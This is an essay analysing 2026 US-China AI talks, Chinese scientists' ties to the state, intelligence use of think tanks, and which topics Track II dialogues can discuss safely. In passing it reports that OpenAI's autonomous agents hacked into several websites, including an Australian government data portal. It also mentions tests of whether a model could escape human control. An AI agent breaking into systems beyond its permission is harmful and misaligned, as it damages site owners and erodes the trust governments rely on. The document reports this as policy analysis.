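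The talks did take place that month, as part of trade negotiations in the United States. Xinhua, China's state news agency, described them as candid, in-depth and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. A few days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called them the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He said the trade negotiators had reached several points of consensus, but on AI he said only that the dialogue had taken place.

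Diplomats and national security officials led the Geneva talks, but the Treasury secretary and a vice premier are in charge of these. The same people therefore handle AI and tariffs, which is the kind of linkage the hawks' argument calls for. But China can use this linkage too. A Chinese negotiator who wants fewer chip restrictions can now raise them in the same meetings as AI safety.

Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September the two governments announced that the presidents had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, meet again in November, and open a channel for AI incidents. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI. The White House gave a similar account but called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial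 intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry continued to call it the China-US AI Dialogue, AFP noted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought the new working groups might help stop disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications. The protocol on terrorists and criminals that Bessent had mentioned in May is absent from these summaries of the September agreement. Negotiators may still be working on it or may have dropped it.

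### The incident channel

The incident channel is the most practical of the September agreements. Bessent has described it as a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. OpenAI had recently acknowledged that its AI agents, which carry out tasks online on their own, had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way. He wrote that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack.

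Scientists couldn't provide this assurance. They might recognise a malfunctioning agent sooner than a diplomat would, but they can't speak for their country's armed forces or intelligence services, and the other government would have little reason to rely on their word. The hawks' argument is very strong on this point.

Stephen Wu, who founded the investment fund Carthage Capital, told AFP that the real questions are what counts as an incident and who sits at each end of the line. He asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify. As of 17 November, the public statements hadn't settled these questions or specified what a government should do after receiving a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments may have settled some of this privately, but a channel that nobody has tested could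 easily fail when they first need it.

Beijing has also been unreliable about answering calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere. A channel that China uses only when relations are good would be least useful in the crises it is meant for.

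### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He added that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

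His two phrases differ in scope. The first covers "any" military decision, which taken literally would include a supply system reordering spare parts, while the second covers only major actions. A pledge that humans will be "involved" could also mean anything from approving a whole campaign to confirming each strike.

Chinese officials described the meeting in more general terms. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry made the same general point but named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi's statement is compatible with what Bessent described, but also with a conversation in which the two presidents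 never discussed weapons.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. In Lima, by contrast, both governments put the commitment in writing. The Shenzhen agreement covers far more military decisions than the 2024 statement, but the public evidence for it is much weaker.

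Trump gave some support to Bessent's account. He told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026) in the Epoch Times report *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*. He also told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But in his APEC speech that week, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He may see no conflict between making a deal with Xi and rejecting international rules, but another government would struggle to tell from these statements what the United States has promised.

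US domestic policy adds to the uncertainty. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. In June Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills to preserve human judgment in military uses of AI, but Congress has not passed either. Autonomous drones don't necessarily contradict what Bessent announced, since small operations might fall outside it. But the administration could show that the agreement is serious by publishing an order that defines which decisions a human must make.

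Bessent also gave CNBC an openly hawkish reason for continuing to compete. He said that Chinese models were "dangerous" and the source of AI-based attacks, so American companies had to stay ahead to defend the country. He can't have been right about every attack, because OpenAI's own agents had broken into websites. Still, the interview shows why he finds the talks easy to defend. He sees keeping humans in charge of military operations as having "nothing to do with competition", so he can ask for it without slowing American companies down.

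### Did the November session take place?

It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue met again in November. The governments had not announced a separate date by 17 November. UDN reported that they had confirmed the 27th and were preparing the session as part of the trade talks. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that the meeting had not yet taken place on 24 November. He proposed that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

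The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen seems to have been separate from this session. Some reporters treated the summit as the AI safety talks, which could suggest that the promised November exchange had already happened. Bessent said in a 10 November speech that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so he seems to have seen the two as related but separate. If officials did meet on the 27th, it would have been the first session since the presidents formally established the dialogue.

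Relations were tense in the meantime. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies can rent remotely. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of creating a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Beijing had meanwhile proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking. The proposal has a similar aim to the protocol that Bessent mentioned in May, but China could have its own reasons for it, and nothing published links it to the talks.

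Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January. Because trade officials run the AI dialogue, it could suffer if the truce collapses.

### What both governments have confirmed

The commitments that go furthest are the ones that only American officials have described.

| | American account | Chinese account |
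| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Written White House summary | Written foreign ministry summary, in nearly the same words |
| Protocol on terrorists and criminals, May 2026 | Bessent said the delegations planned one | Absent from the September summary |
| Regular AI dialogue, September 2026 | Confirmed in writing, as the Super Intelligence Dialogue | Confirmed in writing, as the China-US AI Dialogue |
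| Incident channel, September 2026 | Confirmed in writing | Confirmed in writing |
| Exchange of practices for testing models, November 2026 | Bessent expects it | Absent from the September summary |
| Humans involved in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent, in an interview | A general statement that AI should stay under human control |

Bessent is the main source for the protocol, the exchange of testing practices and the agreement on military decisions. He attended the Shenzhen meeting and leads the American side, so he is well placed to know, but he has an interest in presenting the talks as a success. The Chinese government may have agreed to more than it has published, or Bessent may have described as agreed what the two sides had only discussed.

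This weakens the argument that officials can hold each other to their promises. Washington can hold Beijing to the 2024 statement because the Chinese foreign ministry published it. But if a Chinese drone swarm attacked a ship without human approval, Washington could cite Bessent's interview, and Beijing could reply that it never made such a promise. A text that both sides approved would solve this problem, but the R Street Institute advises against signing one because it expects only the United States to honour it. Hawks who share that worry give up much of the advantage that officials have over scientists.

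### Hawks who think official talks are also a trap

Some hawks object to the official channel as well. Butler's "No" to collaboration with China on AI presumably covers it. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, who had chaired the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, made the fuller argument in *No Substitute for Victory* (2024). The Foreign Affairs essay, written a month before Geneva, covers Biden's China policy as a whole. They argued that Biden's officials were too concerned with managing the rivalry and that America should try to win it. They thought diplomacy aimed at cooperation could leave Americans complacent while Beijing continued as before.

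For AI, the danger would be that the meetings become valuable to the officials who run them. A president who wants a successful summit might postpone new chip controls, and Beijing could encourage the delay by offering more talks. McGuire's worry about concessions is a milder version of this argument.

The events of November 2026 gave this fear less support than one might expect. Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week as the summit, and Xi still received Trump warmly. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence. Trump had allowed those sales in December 2025, before the AI talks resumed, so they can't have been a concession in the talks.

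But the Chinese side clearly hopes for concessions. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily a week before the summit, accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls and should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent has acknowledged differences between his department and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, though he has since played them down. A hawk might reasonably worry about which department is running the AI dialogue.

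Broken promises are a further reason for distrust. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets to help its companies. Some security researchers saw less Chinese hacking of American companies around that time, but the cybersecurity firm FireEye found the decline had started a year before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The pledge made the accusation easier to state, which fits the argument for official talks, but it didn't stop the hacking.

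The 2015 pledge was also easier to check than the promises about AI. Companies and intelligence agencies can often trace a hack, but almost nobody outside a military can tell whether a human or a program chose a target. A hawk who thinks the 2015 agreement failed should therefore expect even less from the Shenzhen one.

Still, hawks have a reason to accept the talks, because they can be useful without trust. The incident channel would help if both governments wanted to avoid an accidental war, even if they lied to each other about everything else. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects only modest cooperation of this kind. He told AFP that a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and that Trump's confidence in America's lead gave him "more leeway" to approve discussions. EconoTimes reports that Chan thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges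 of non-sensitive technical information.

Hawks can easily accept talks this limited, because they don't require Washington to relax its chip controls or slow its companies down. Pottinger and Gallagher's worry would become more pressing if the talks began to produce binding commitments, because American officials could then trade something away, which scientists at a private meeting can't do. Hawks who want the government to handle AI diplomacy because only it can bargain are also accepting the risk that it makes a bad deal.

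## Do Chinese scientists speak for themselves or for their government?

In official talks, Americans know that everyone on the Chinese side speaks for Beijing. Many hawks think Chinese scientists who meet Americans privately speak for Beijing just as much but don't admit it. This is their main reason for treating the two channels differently.

Most prominent Chinese AI experts work for a state university or research institute, which may have to approve the invitation and may want to read the speech in advance. Afterwards someone may ask the expert to report what the Americans said, and a 2017 law obliges Chinese citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The American professors they meet usually have no such duties. In the fullest version of the hawks' argument, the meeting is therefore official only on the Chinese side, and Beijing gets a friendly hearing from people who think they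 are talking to colleagues.

Critics of Sanders's panel made parts of this argument. Fox News described Tsinghua University as "CCP-funded" (funded by the Chinese Communist Party) and noted that the science ministry backs the committee both guests belong to. Stoll called the two men "closely linked" to the Party, and Grogan, in Townhall, called them "top Chinese AI officials". The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* makes the boldest claim, that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centres through Sanders.

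Some of these claims have much better evidence than others. Tsinghua depends on the state, as China's other leading universities do, and both guests have links to the government. But Xue Lan is a professor who advises the government, so calling him an official exaggerates his role.

There is much less evidence of a campaign run through the panel. Rosen relies on an OpenAI report from June 2026, two months after the event. It described users in China who had generated social media comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI found no sign that the material had spread much beyond the operation's own accounts. Xue and Zeng Yi, by contrast, spoke under their own names, and neither mentioned data centres in the remarks that Pekingnology transcribed.

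### The posts of Xue, Zeng and Yao

The table draws mainly on the profiles in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) and on Sanders's introductions at the panel.

| | Main posts | Role in Chinese policy | Role abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xue Lan | Professor at Tsinghua; dean of its Institute for AI International Governance and of Schwarzman College | Chairs the national expert committee on AI governance; advises the State Council, China's cabinet | Has signed IDAIS statements; senior fellow at Brookings |
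| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Member of the same committee | Served on the UN's AI advisory body; briefed the Security Council on AI |
| Andrew Yao | Head of Tsinghua's College of AI and of its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences | Helps lead China's AI safety association | Turing Award winner; co-founder of IDAIS |

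Xue, Zeng and Yao all owe their positions at least partly to the state. University presidents in China are generally Party officials, according to Singer and colleagues, so deans work under people the Party trusts. The science ministry announced the expert committee and its members in 2019, so the government chose Xue and Zeng. Sanders introduced Xue as the committee's current chair in 2026, though Singer and colleagues had written a year earlier that he "was" the chair. Zeng's institute does for the city of Beijing roughly what a national AI safety institute does for a country. Yao has less of a policy role, but Xi sent him a public letter praising his scientific work.

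Zeng is open about his connections. According to Fox News, which garbled his name, he told TIME that he was "highly involved in policymaking" through national committees.

These posts show that the government values the men's advice and can take the posts away, but not that it tells them what to say. Governments appoint scientists to committees partly to hear things officials don't already know. Xue's fellowship at Brookings doesn't mean he speaks for Brookings, either. But Brookings can only end a fellowship, while the Chinese state can end a career or stop someone from leaving the country, as it did with the founders of Manus. Even scientists who have never received an instruction may therefore be careful about what they say.

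### How closely Beijing manages private meetings

The most detailed evidence comes from talks on nuclear weapons. Wheeler reviewed these meetings in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (2014), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. Chinese participants had told Americans that they held regular coordination sessions beforehand. Wheeler treats it as normal practice for the Chinese side to review and approve prepared remarks, but Americans didn't know how much further the control went. He found that Chinese participants were skilled at avoiding questions and that the Chinese side was reluctant to send its best-informed strategists.

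Some organisations on the Chinese side exist to explain government policy. When the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association opened in 2001, China's state news agency called it the country's first non-governmental organisation in its field. A vice premier said its job was to convey China's "principled stance and policy" to the outside world. The association is affiliated with the foreign ministry, according to Pacific Forum (2024), which worked with it on a series of nuclear talks. The other Chinese partner in that series had ties to the army.

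A Canadian organiser of such talks reached a harsher conclusion in *China-Canada Dialogue* (2021), published by the Centre for International Policy Studies in Ottawa. He had attended many Track 2 meetings in Asia and found that the people Beijing sent came "only to deliver a message". In the Canadian case, Chinese officials, some with unofficial titles, told influential Canadians what Ottawa should do to win China's favour. He didn't think this counted as Track 2.

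Beijing also treats scholars' visits as useful to its diplomacy. Zhuang's *Chinese scholars visit Washington in attempt to spur academic exchanges* describes a group led by Yu Tiejun of Peking University that attended a three-day conference at a Washington think tank. China's ambassador publicly praised such exchanges. After the group returned, the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs received an American delegation in Beijing.

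Most of this evidence is about foreign policy experts, whose job is to explain their country's position. Computer scientists may have more freedom on technical questions. Wheeler quotes Li Bin, a physicist who used to work in China's nuclear weapons institutes, on how his colleagues began joining international dialogues in the late 1980s. They chose technical subjects, such as how to verify cuts in weapons, and made friends with foreign scientists by working through graphs and formulas. Wheeler is a little wary of this account, because Chinese experts usually describe their participation as sincere and benign.

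The American side of these meetings had government ties too. A Pentagon agency began paying for the nuclear talks in 2004, and American officials attended in growing numbers. The Naval Postgraduate School helped with the Pacific Forum series. In the Thailand series on AI, the experts from both countries had "close government ties", according to DefenseScoop, and the Americans briefed the Pentagon. The claim that only the Chinese side is official is wrong for several of the best-documented dialogues. It fits IDAIS better, because most of the Western participants are academics.

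But American participants can disagree with their government more freely than Chinese participants can. Wheeler often found Americans contradicting one another in front of the Chinese, and some of the groups that organise these talks regularly criticise American nuclear policy. He describes the Chinese debate on nuclear strategy as far less open.

### What Chinese spies have done with think tanks

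China's intelligence services have used a think tank to mislead foreigners. The fullest account is *Spies and lies*, a 2022 book by Alex Joske, a former analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. It is about the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency, and draws on classified Chinese documents and interviews with defectors and intelligence officers.

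The main case is the China Reform Forum, a Beijing think tank that foreigners thought was reform-minded and unusually close to the leadership. In Kuo's *‘Spies and Lies’* (2023), an interview for The Diplomat, Joske explains that a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) had run the forum since its founding. The bureau's undercover officers met foreign scholars, diplomats and politicians, often claimed that China would "inevitably" become a democracy, and offered to arrange meetings with Chinese leaders and other supposed reformers. The US embassy treated many of the officers as sources and quoted them in dozens of cables. Some were also running agents in the United States and trying to blackmail or corrupt the scholars they met.

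The forum also produced the theory of China's "peaceful rise", which Zheng Bijian, a senior propaganda official, popularised in a speech in November 2003. Henry Kissinger described it as a "quasi-official policy statement", according to The National Interest's *How Spies Spread the Myth of China’s Peaceful Rise*. Joske believes that the MSS picked Zheng as the forum's figurehead. This is the most relevant point for the scientists, because a figurehead doesn't have to be a spy and may even be more useful if he believes what he says.

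Joske connects these operations with united front work, the Party's effort to win influence through people and groups outside it. United front organisations build networks of sympathetic people, from which the MSS often recruits. *Spies and lies* (Hall, 2023), an academic review of Joske's book, describes the best-known of these organisations, the United Front Work Department, as aiming to co-opt or control Chinese communities abroad. The Cipher Brief's *Spies and Lies* contrasts Russian practice with Chinese influence operations, which tend to target influential individuals rather than whole populations. A small meeting of experts suits that approach better than a livestream.

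*How China's Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled* (Ku, 2023) retells two further cases, both involving American organisations. In the 1980s the financier George Soros set up a China Fund to support independent groups in China. The authorities made it work with a Chinese partner that turned out to be a front led by a senior MSS agent, and the partner gained respectability from Soros's name. Later, undercover MSS officers became involved with the U.S.-China Policy Foundation, which unknowingly introduced them to some of America's leading China scholars.

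Julian Ku, a law professor at Hofstra University, accepts that this happened but thinks Joske exaggerates its effect. American leaders wanted good relations with China for their own reasons and were busy with terrorism and wars in the Middle East. China also seemed to fit the theory in the early 2000s, because it was not yet pressing its claims in the South China Sea. Ku suspects American policy would have been much the same without the spies. He advises Americans to apply an "MSS discount" to what most Chinese contacts tell them, but not to cut off contact.

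Joske's cases show that a welcoming Beijing think tank can be a front and that experienced Americans can miss this for years. But they give no reason to think that Xue, Zeng or Yao is an intelligence officer. The officers Joske describes were posing as scholars, whereas these three have long public records of research, and Yao has won a Turing Award. A hawk's more plausible worry is that the Party will use sincere scientists to persuade Americans that China shares their fears about AI, as it used Zheng to persuade them that China's rise would be peaceful.

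### How China got an AI safety association

The strongest evidence that some Chinese scientists act on their own convictions is that they persuaded their government to support an AI safety body. Singer and colleagues reconstructed this from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. One of the colleagues, Oliver Guest, also co-wrote the 2023 guide for organisers of scientist-led dialogues, so he probably had some sympathy for the people involved. But he and his co-authors openly report how little the body has done.

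In the late 2010s, a small group of Chinese scientists was already worried about catastrophic risks from AI, while the government was more concerned with censoring AI output. In 2023, several of these scientists signed an international statement on the risk of human extinction from AI and attended the first IDAIS meeting. Britain and the United States then set up AI safety institutes, and some of the Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark, who later spoke on Sanders's panel, talked about the idea, and several Chinese panelists then said they liked it.

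Safety-minded Chinese experts also had a practical argument to offer officials. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, and foreign experts told the Chinese they would need an institute to be considered for an invitation. The Chinese experts pressed their government to create one, and Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed to own it.

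Zeng's behaviour in this period doesn't look closely managed. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In September he showed a United Nations audience a slide naming a national research network that the government had not yet announced. He may have had permission, but several groups were then bidding for the role, and he looks more like a scientist promoting his own project.

The China AI Safety and Development Association finally opened in Paris in February 2025, as a coalition of existing institutions. Its exact relationship with the government is still unclear. Sheehan was told that it comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official from that agency has publicly confirmed the government's backing. In late 2025 the association had no staff or budget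 of its own, whereas Britain's institute had £50 million a year and more than a hundred employees.

A hawk can use the same history to argue the opposite. Singer and colleagues think the scientists' concern is authentic, but that the government backs them mainly because it wants a place in international discussions. The association's main job is to represent China abroad. Its website exists only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the Chinese order. Xue, Zeng and Yao have all helped lead this government-backed body since 2025, which makes it harder to describe them as purely private citizens.

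The scientists can be sincere and still be useful to the Party, so both readings can be right. It is less clear how much they have influenced the Party. In April 2025 China's top leaders held a study session on AI, and the official summary included a warning about "unprecedented risks and challenges". Singer and colleagues suggest the scientists may have contributed to this. But the leaders could have reached that view through other advisers, and their main priority was still using AI for economic growth.

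### Whose line did Xue and Zeng take?

Xue's remarks at the panel were closest to the government's position when he described China's rules for online information. He said the rules keep information safe for children and society, and that newer ones are meant to make it accurate and true. He did not mention political censorship, though Singer and colleagues write that the safety checks in China's 2023 rules for generative AI mainly aimed to prevent politically sensitive content. Congressional staff who relied on Xue's description alone would have missed one of the rules' main purposes.

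Zeng also repeated other official themes. He said that China was balancing innovation with safety, which is close to the Party's own wording, and that the two countries should help poorer ones catch up in AI, which China's action plan for global AI governance also emphasises. He cited China's new rules for humanlike chatbots, which he said ten ministries had issued together, as something the country was doing well.

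But Xue also admitted that China's system "still has weaknesses and problems here and there" and said that regulators are always trying to catch up with technology. A Chinese official could probably have made these mild criticisms too. His criticism of existing international efforts is more interesting because it included the UN's, and Beijing wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI.

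At the panel, Zeng departed further from official policy by supporting the call to stop superintelligence. China has not endorsed that call and wants its companies to develop AI quickly. Zeng also said that scientists should keep a "very independent role" and tell the truth regardless of who benefits. This would be an odd message for a government to script, because people would then ask whether Chinese scientists have that independence, though a hawk might scoff at hearing it from a member of a state committee.

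Neither man criticised the Party, or named a Chinese company or model as a source of danger. Their fellow panelists were blunter about the US government. David Krueger said it had done "essentially nothing" and called the Senate's failure to discuss the problem seriously "appalling". The transcript doesn't show whether the Chinese guests were being cautious or polite, or simply think better of their government's record.

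Chinese scientists also warn about AI at home. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao said that people might be creating a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that if they did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". That is at least as alarming as anything Zeng told Sanders. Beijing could still find Chinese warnings convenient when they encourage Americans to slow down, but it can't have invented them just for an American audience.

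### If the scientists are controlled, what follows?

If Beijing approves every word a Chinese scientist says abroad, Americans can learn from each remark what the government is willing to have said in its name. If Zeng needed permission to call for a stop to superintelligence in front of an American senator, someone in Beijing was comfortable with that message. This wouldn't show that the Chinese government would accept a ban, but it would give American diplomats a reason to ask.

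Chinese experts sometimes signal a policy before the government announces it. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, called in Davos for the two governments to revive their official AI talks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The governments agreed to do so in May. Zhao may have been testing the idea for Beijing or arguing for his own view. Either way, Americans who listened to him in January would have had a hint of what China might accept. The newsletter cautions that views like his are not official policy, though they help shape debate in China.

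A Chinese participant who has to report to Beijing also tells it what Americans think. The Canadian organiser saw this happen in private talks between Iranians and Americans. For years the Iranians mostly read out statements, but they usually reported back home that the people they most wanted to influence weren't convinced. A hawk who wants Beijing to understand that America is determined to stay ahead should be glad if the scientists report back.

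Chinese officials are under tighter control than professors, so control alone isn't a reason to prefer talking to officials. Americans learned more from Xue at the panel than from the foreign ministry spokeswoman, who in September would say only that the two sides were in touch.

The risk of Chinese spying that worries hawks also exists in official talks. Sheehan lists the Ministry of State Security (MSS) among the bodies that help test AI models for cyber vulnerabilities, so an official exchange on testing methods might involve the MSS even if none of its officers attend. This doesn't make the talks a mistake, but American officials would have to prepare for them much as they would want scientists to prepare for theirs.

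Officials do know more about secret matters. After an informal nuclear meeting in March 2024, the US State Department said that Track 2 talks could be "beneficial" but could not replace talks between people able to "speak authoritatively" about closely held subjects, according to The Express Tribune. This is a good reason to hold official talks as well. It also weakens the hawks' view that the scientists represent their government, because someone who doesn't know what the government is thinking can't reliably speak for it.

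Sheehan describes a similar problem on the official side. The Chinese who are best at dealing with Americans often have little power, while those with power often have little experience of foreigners or interest in them. The main regulator of Chinese AI models, for example, mostly deals with domestic matters. He admits that some of this is informed speculation, since outsiders can't easily see how Chinese agencies compete. If he is right, advisers such as Xue may sometimes explain Chinese policy better than the officials who come to the talks.

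### What an unofficial speaker can fake

A hawk can reply that the problem is hidden government control. Americans know that a vice premier follows instructions, and they can treat his remarks accordingly. They don't know whether a professor is following instructions, and Beijing can exploit that uncertainty in ways that wouldn't work with an official.

The main advantage for a government of speaking through people who seem independent is that they can fake disagreement with it. The officers at the China Reform Forum claimed to be liberals working for change inside the system, so their listeners thought they were hearing what the leadership wouldn't say openly. The officers could tell them that China would inevitably become a democracy, which no vice premier could have said. A government can also fake agreement. If a diplomat and an apparently independent scientist both say that China wants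 to slow down, an American may count two sources when there is only one.

Both tricks rely on people not knowing who the speaker works for. Before the discussion began, Sanders told the audience that Xue and Zeng sit on the national committee, and Fox News had described their links to the ministry before the event. The audience might still have given the word "scientist" too much weight, but the two men's affiliations were public.

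A scientist's independence also matters more for some claims than for others. Americans can judge Zeng's claim that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence safe without knowing how independent he is, because Krueger and Tegmark said much the same and other researchers can check their reasons. Claims about what China intends are harder to check, so Ku's skepticism is justified there. Americans can test some of them against what Chinese companies and laboratories do. In late 2025, according to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that had signed an international set of safety commitments had fulfilled them, although many foreign companies hadn't either. But the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory had published tests of dangerous capabilities using software from Britain's safety institute.

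Some Americans already hold private talks with people who may be close to Chinese intelligence. The China Institute of Contemporary International Relations, which reportedly belongs to the Ministry of State Security, has held a dialogue on cybersecurity with the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Around the time Trump first took office, an American participant wrote in CFR's *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* that the Chinese repeatedly asked whether the new administration would continue official talks. He thought the unofficial meetings would matter even more if it didn't. Cui Liru, a former president of the Chinese institute, was on the board of the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2014.

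Unlike many of the China Reform Forum's visitors, these Americans could find out whom they were dealing with. The risk is greater at a closed meeting with unfamiliar Chinese organisations, especially if the hosts don't publish a guest list. Publishing participants' names and government posts would let outsiders spot a doubtful affiliation, but it might discourage some Chinese scientists from attending.

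## Could unofficial dialogues give away American know-how?

Hawks can worry about leaks even if Xue and Zeng speak entirely for themselves, because a Chinese scientist doesn't need instructions from Beijing to take home something useful that an American has let slip. They have more reason to worry if participants have to report to the state. None of the panel's critics described above raised this concern, probably because the panel was livestreamed and people rarely reveal secrets in public. Senator Richard Blumenthal did fear theft, but he was talking about the official channel.

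Guest and Williams (2024) examined in detail which subjects Americans and Chinese can discuss without leaking anything sensitive. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that also published the 2023 guide for organisers, published their paper, *Topics for track IIs*. They want such dialogues to go well, and Fynn Heide, whose organisation runs IDAIS, gave them comments. But they take the risk seriously enough to mark some subjects as dangerous.

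### Two kinds of leak

The first risk, which Guest and Williams call proliferation, is that someone at the meeting passes on knowledge that helps a rival build AI systems with more offensive or "dual-use" abilities. Dual-use abilities serve both harmful and beneficial purposes. Writing sophisticated code is one example, because the same skill helps with cyberattacks.

The second is "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which a participant reveals, against his government's wishes, how good his country's systems are. He can do this without explaining how they work. The disclosure may be deliberate, to win the other side's trust, or accidental, for example while describing which research areas American companies are investing in.

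Disclosure can hurt the United States in several ways. If Beijing learned that America was very strong in AI cyber defence, it could invest in better attacks or compete in some other way. If it learned that the AI running an American power grid was fragile, it would know what to attack. Beijing might act more boldly if it had less reason to fear unknown American weapons. Disclosure might also speed up an arms race, but research findings conflict. In one mathematical model, more information makes a race more dangerous, while in a later one this happens only where a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Guest and Williams think national security is the firmer reason to worry.

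Their brief covers only leaks from the subjects on the agenda. It leaves out spying that attendance makes easier, such as the recruitment attempts by Chinese intelligence officers that Joske describes. A hawk could therefore accept everything in the brief and still object to the meetings.

### How IAPS sorts the subjects

Guest and Williams ask whether people can discuss a subject usefully without non-public information. A discussion that needs unpublished technical detail risks proliferation, and one that needs unpublished facts about what a country's systems can do risks disclosure. The table summarizes their results.

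| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety practices at companies | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave | Which company has just adopted a practice, or audit details that expose a model's design or training data |
| National rules | Whether a country needs one AI regulator or several | Dangerous abilities seen in unreleased models, or a government's plans for AI |
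| International rules | Red lines and new institutions | Evidence from experiments on unreleased models |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Norms for publishing research, or bodies like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons | How companies protect model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned |
| How catastrophes could happen | Published research | Problems observed in unreleased systems |
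| Technical safety methods | Detecting abnormal behaviour, or stopping systems from seeking power | Better ways to train models on human feedback |
| Testing models | Auditors' access to models, and tests of whether a model could escape human control | Tests of whether a model could help build weapons or attack computers |

IDAIS has mostly stayed in the middle column. Guest and Williams mention its red lines as something further dialogues could refine. Its London statement comes closer to the other column because it warns about cyberattacks, and Guest and Williams note that people who dwell on one danger may seem to have seen evidence of it. But Anthropic has said publicly that its Mythos model is highly adept at finding software vulnerabilities, so a warning from scientists adds little to what Beijing can already read.

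### From a remark to a leak

Suppose an American researcher tells a closed meeting that companies should hire outsiders to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and gives the example of an American company that started doing this in the spring. She means to recommend a good practice, and she explains nothing about how the model works. Guest and Williams point out that her listeners might take this as evidence that the company's systems could plausibly help make such a weapon. One listener mentions it at his institute, and someone there concludes that the Americans have an unreleased model with knowledge of biological weapons.

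He may be wrong, because a cautious company might run the test years before it needed to. The mistake could still do harm if Chinese developers then raced to match a model that didn't exist. The researcher could have avoided this by citing published work to recommend the practice and leaving out the company and the date.

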